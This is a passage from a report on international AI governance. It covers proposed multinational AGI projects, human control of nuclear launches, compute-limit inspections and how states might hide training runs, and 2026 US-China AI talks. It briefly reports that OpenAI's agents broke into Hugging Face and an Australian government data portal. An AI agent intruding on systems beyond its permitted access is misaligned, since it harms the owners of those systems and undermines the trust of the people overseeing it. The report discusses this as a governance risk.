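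Hausenloy and colleagues chose not to address whether governments would agree to this. The closest precedent is discouraging. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, starting with the mines. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could veto the punishment of violators.

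The Soviet Union proposed that the United States destroy its bombs before controls began, and it insisted on keeping its veto in the Security Council. Soviet leaders expected the United States and its friends to outvote them in the new authority. They were also building their own bomb, which they tested in 1949. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

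Both disagreements would recur with MAGIC. If the leader handed over its best models first, it would lose its advantage before it knew that its rivals had stopped, but if the rivals stopped first, the leader would still be ahead and they would have only its word that it would follow. China would have the same reason to fear a majority of American allies as the Soviet Union did. No government could agree to this without a way to verify that the others were complying.

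Baruch based his plan on a report by a State Department committee. The committee proposed spreading atomic plants among countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its own territory would gain no decisive advantage. The seizure would warn other countries, which would have plants of their own. The equivalent for AGI would be data centres of similar size in several countries. Forethought's project would not meet this standard, because half its data centres would be in the United States.

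### Projects for middle powers

Other recent proposals leave out the United States as well as China. One motive is the fear of losing access to American AI. Leicht wrote just after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. Foreign users lost access as a side effect.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries that adopt American or Chinese systems can lose access or have their data stolen, while countries that refuse them fall behind. They propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with some AI capability, pool their computing power, researchers and data. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

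*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book to explain why pooling would help. Writing a book costs the same however many people read it, so countries can share that cost and then each pay to print their own copies. Members would govern the partnership collectively, and it would have a few core facilities and keep as much of its hardware as possible inside member states.

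Leicht's version is more detailed. The most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, which would spend about $500 billion over four years:

- $275 billion to $300 billion would go on chips and data centres.
- About $80 billion would go on keeping voters and local industries on side, for example by subsidising electricity.
- Staff would cost about $65 billion, including packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each for about seven founders.
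- The project would spend $25 billion on renting computers until its own were ready, and another $25 billion on buying existing AI firms.

The founders would run the project like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it, but the czars would stay out of technical decisions. Spreading data centres across several countries would make it harder for one government to seize everything. Leicht worries more about members leaving, since the United States could offer one of them chips or investment to do so. He would have members irrevocably commit most of their money and infrastructure.

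An EU project would include nuclear-armed France, which could threaten to withhold its money and nuclear-generated electricity, although Leicht does not describe a French veto. A coalition that excluded both France and Britain would lose Mistral and the researchers in London. It could still have Dutch lithography, German optics, Japanese materials and South Korean memory, because the states with this leverage have no nuclear weapons of their own. The obstacle to such a coalition is that these states rely on American nuclear weapons for protection.

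These plans are meant to give middle powers a frontier system of their own, including for defence, so they do not keep armed forces out. Leicht suggests that governments see the project as an investment in "a vital defence contractor", and some members might want data centres for national security work. Abecassis and colleagues object to American open models partly because Meta's licence forbids most military uses, and defence planners cannot rely on a system they may not be allowed to use.

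An international AI project that starts as civilian could later take on military work, as Airbus did, the precedent its supporters like best. A 2025 opinion article in the Taipei Times, for example, calls for an "Airbus for AI". European governments created Airbus to compete with Boeing, and it began with passenger jets. It now also builds military aircraft and owns half of ArianeGroup, which makes the missiles for France's nuclear submarines.

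### Too slow, or one racer too many

The main objection to international projects is that they would be too slow to win. Airbus was founded in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. The members of ITER, a fusion project that *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* cites as another precedent, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research operations to begin in 2034. If AGI arrives in the next ten years, a project at that pace will finish too late to matter.

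Forethought accepts that an international project could be more bureaucratic and fall behind. To prevent this, it proposes starting with a small group, letting the United States make routine decisions, hiring companies that already lead the field, and paying for training runs three or even ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Intelsat launched its first satellite within a year of its founding, which supports the argument that an international project can move quickly. But it was quick partly because one company from one nuclear-armed country was in charge. Sharing control more equally would protect the members better but probably slow the project.

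Leicht hopes that a middle-power project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch. It would need American help. AI agents already do much of the work at leading laboratories, and the project would have to rent them from its competitors until it had its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing frontier language models. The project would also have to hire many people from American laboratories to learn their methods, and Leicht expects this option to disappear as the laboratories become more secretive.

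Leicht thinks such a project would be worth the money only if it reached the frontier. A "fast follower" that stayed a few months behind would be no use if the United States kept its best models secret, and unnecessary if it didn't, because other countries could buy access. He predicts that no government will take that risk. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise advises middle powers not to try to match the superpowers in every part of AI.

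If the project did succeed, it could make the race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding a third equally matched team to a race between two bitter enemies raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent if nobody knows anyone's capabilities, and from 67 to 75 per cent if everybody knows everyone's. A weak newcomer would matter less, because the leader would not have to cut its precautions to stay ahead of it. The danger would grow as the project approached the frontier, which is also when it would become useful to its members.

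This objection does not apply to MAGIC, which would replace all its competitors. It applies only partly to Forethought's project, which would merge the leading American companies with allied countries' efforts and leave China as the main rival. Forethought wants at least a temporary monopoly so that the project can pause for a few months at dangerous moments. But including allies would give more countries access to the project's secrets. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* commented that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could rule it out. If a member leaked the model, rivals would benefit from work the project had funded.

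A middle-power project could also reduce the number of racers if its members offered to give it up. Forethought suggests that democracies outside the United States could threaten to build their own AGI, or buy many chips and promise to use them only in a joint project. The United States might then let them share control of its own project. This would work only if Washington believed they could catch up, so they would need to spend a lot of money on their own project even though they hoped to abandon it.

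Forethought doubts that governments will agree to an international project under present conditions, but wants a detailed design ready in case a sudden event changes their minds. A draft treaty could save months of negotiation, but data centres take years to build, so the project would have to start with companies' existing ones, most of which are in the United States.

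## Can agreements keep advanced AI apart from strategic arsenals?

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China, so the first mover will probably be in a nuclear-armed state. The two governments could still agree to limit what its systems connect to and what anyone builds. An agreement might contain any of three limits:

- AI never makes the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Armed forces do not use the most capable AI systems.
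- Nobody develops AI above an agreed capability threshold.

So far governments have made promises mainly about nuclear launches, where a limit costs them least.

### Human control of nuclear launches

In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. China endorsed a narrower principle in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" after a meeting in Lima. Neither statement is a treaty or provides for inspections.

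The other five nuclear-armed states (Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) joined neither statement. Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 factsheet by Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association for recent assurances from several countries, but doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a red line. Russia's absence matters most because its arsenal is so large.

Votes at the UN General Assembly also show the limits of the consensus. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against. A year later, more than 110 states supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia were among the few that opposed it. That resolution covered much more than launch decisions, so a government could vote against it and still intend to keep people in charge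 of launches.

The Western promise covers actions that inform a decision, while the Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision. The difference could matter a great deal in a crisis. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data and reports that 200 missiles are on their way. A president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, but would have little to base it on except that report.

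In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. An officer could not reason this way if he saw only an AI system's conclusion and not the satellite data behind it.

Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make some launch decisions more rational, but they worry that leaders who don't understand its weaknesses will rely on it too much and that adversaries could manipulate it. They also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

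Even if every nuclear power kept people in charge of launches, a state could own both an arsenal and AGI. It could use AGI to find its rival's submarines, design interceptors and plan a disarming strike, and its president could then order the strike in person. Human control makes accidental war less likely but does not address a rival's fear of a deliberate attack.

### An "AI cartel"

Keeping the most capable systems out of the armed forces would address that fear more directly, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as military AI. In the RAND and Perry World House volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. AI's civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often functionally identical, so inspectors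 checking for violations would also learn a state's military and economic secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe would therefore start by making military AI recognisable. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set and enforce common standards for military systems. These might include watermarks that outsiders could verify, separate hardware or special safety procedures. Not every country would need to join. Companies would have commercial reasons to take part, since governments might pay more for systems that met the standards, exclude other suppliers from lucrative markets and help pay for compliance.

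For example, member states might allow their armed forces to use only certified models that run on separate chips in declared data centres. Inspectors could check those sites and leave most civilian ones alone. Once members could see how much military AI each had, they could negotiate limits on it. The cartel by itself would not keep AGI out of the armed forces.

The main difficulty is that an army doesn't need a military version of a model. A system that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network can also find them in an air-defence network. Officers could use the civilian version through an ordinary account or copy it onto their own computers. A watermark in a model's output would help only if inspectors saw the output, and they would not see a secret target list. Even Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and foreign inspectors would probably see less.

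The Chemical Weapons Convention also has to regulate materials with both civilian and military uses. Chlorine, for example, can purify water or kill people. The treaty treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Inspectors can compare a factory's stocks with its stated business, and a chemical attack leaves victims and residues. An army that used a civilian AI model to plan an attack, however, might leave no evidence of that use outside its own computers.

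It might be easier to limit the weapons that AI would make more dangerous. The missile shield that Pimpale imagines would need about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and other states could detect a deployment on that scale. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. After a 1974 amendment, it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only 100 interceptors each, at a single site. The United States withdrew in 2002. A new treaty could cover interceptors and submarine-tracking satellites without requiring anyone to inspect software, but it would not prevent a cyberattack on nuclear command systems.

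### How inspectors could check a training run

A ban on AI above a capability threshold would remove the need to ask who was using such a system. But developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so an agreement would probably limit the number of calculations in a training run instead. The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

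The number of calculations is roughly

number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time.

Suppose governments set the limit at 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and might achieve 40 per cent of that in a training run. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 29 days, while 1,000 would take nearly eight years. Including servers and cooling, the larger cluster would use about 140 megawatts, as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. A project big enough to break the limit quickly would therefore be hard to hide.

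Inspectors could combine several checks:

1. **Count the chips.** A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips. Each chip would have a serial number, and governments would declare which data centre held it. Inspectors would compare these declarations with the factories' records and visit data centres to check a sample.
2. **Search for hidden sites.** Analysts would use satellite images and electricity records to look for undeclared buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems.
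3. **Monitor declared sites.** Inspectors would measure power use and the traffic between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly and their power use tends to rise and fall together. Chips that serve customers usually work in smaller groups.
4. **Check the calculations.** In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, while the developer records the data and settings. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they led from one saved copy to the next.
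5. **Test the finished model.** If a permitted model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, governments could lower the limit.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a developer used 2 per cent of its chips for secret training, and inspecting any one of those chips would reveal the training, a random sample of 200 chips would catch the developer 98 per cent of the time. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the secret training would use 2,000 chips and take about four years to reach the limit.

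Nuclear powers have accepted intrusive inspections before. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Those inspectors were looking for objects the size of a missile stage, whereas a trained AI model could fit on a few hard drives.

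### What could escape them

A reliable count of chips would have to include those already missing. If Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is right, a single cluster containing all of them could reach the limit in under five days. A government could also hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which might use several times as much electricity as the data centre, or spread training across ten small sites. Slow connections between the sites would delay training but might not prevent it.

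Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. If the number needed to train an equally capable model halved every eight months, then in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-calculation run with one-eighth as many. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would eventually affect ordinary companies and universities.

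After a model has learned to predict text, developers now train it further by having it attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing the successful attempts. During much of this training the chips are generating answers, as they would for customers, so power and traffic measurements might not reveal that training is under way. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were calculating, and developers would be reluctant to share them with a rival state.

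Governments would be most reluctant to admit inspectors to secret military data centres. An agreement that exempted these sites would restrain civilian developers and leave the armed forces free to build the most capable systems. That would be worse than no agreement for anyone who wants to keep AGI away from arsenals.

Imperfect inspections could still make restraint more attractive. In the first game described earlier, each state got 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a state that secretly races, and catch it early enough for the other state to join the race, so that both get 2. Restraint is then the better choice if the probability that the rival restrains itself is above

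2(1 − d)/(3 − d).

This threshold falls from about 67 per cent without inspections to 40 per cent if inspectors catch half of all violations, and to about 18 per cent if they catch 80 per cent.

Even if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, a state that is confident its rival will hold back does better by holding back too when d is above 1/3. Inspections can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but only if the other state has time to respond.

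Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push governments to accept inspections. The United States and China have not agreed to inspections in their talks.

### The US-China dialogue

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

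The incident channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a war. OpenAI's agents have already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington would assure Beijing that a similar intrusion into Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

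InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the planned US-China channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents would qualify, or what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and would then need a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

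玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described a more ambitious agenda for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggested that the two sides could define and grade serious risks, set deadlines for reporting incidents, and decide what should happen if one of them failed to report. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would help if the two governments ever negotiated a capability threshold, though neither has proposed one.

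Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on a more specific rule, that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

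This would cover far more than the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement was missing from every written statement released after the talks, so the details come from Bessent's account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" or how much a person must do. A commander who approved an AI-generated list of 500 targets without reading it might satisfy the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

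The understanding also leaves each country free to build more capable systems. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected.

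Trump's position on regulation is unclear. He told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He might mean that each country should write its own, which would give neither a way to check on the other.

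It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 24 November, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Even a successful meeting would probably have produced only modest results. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP beforehand that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi may return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expects them to meet (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
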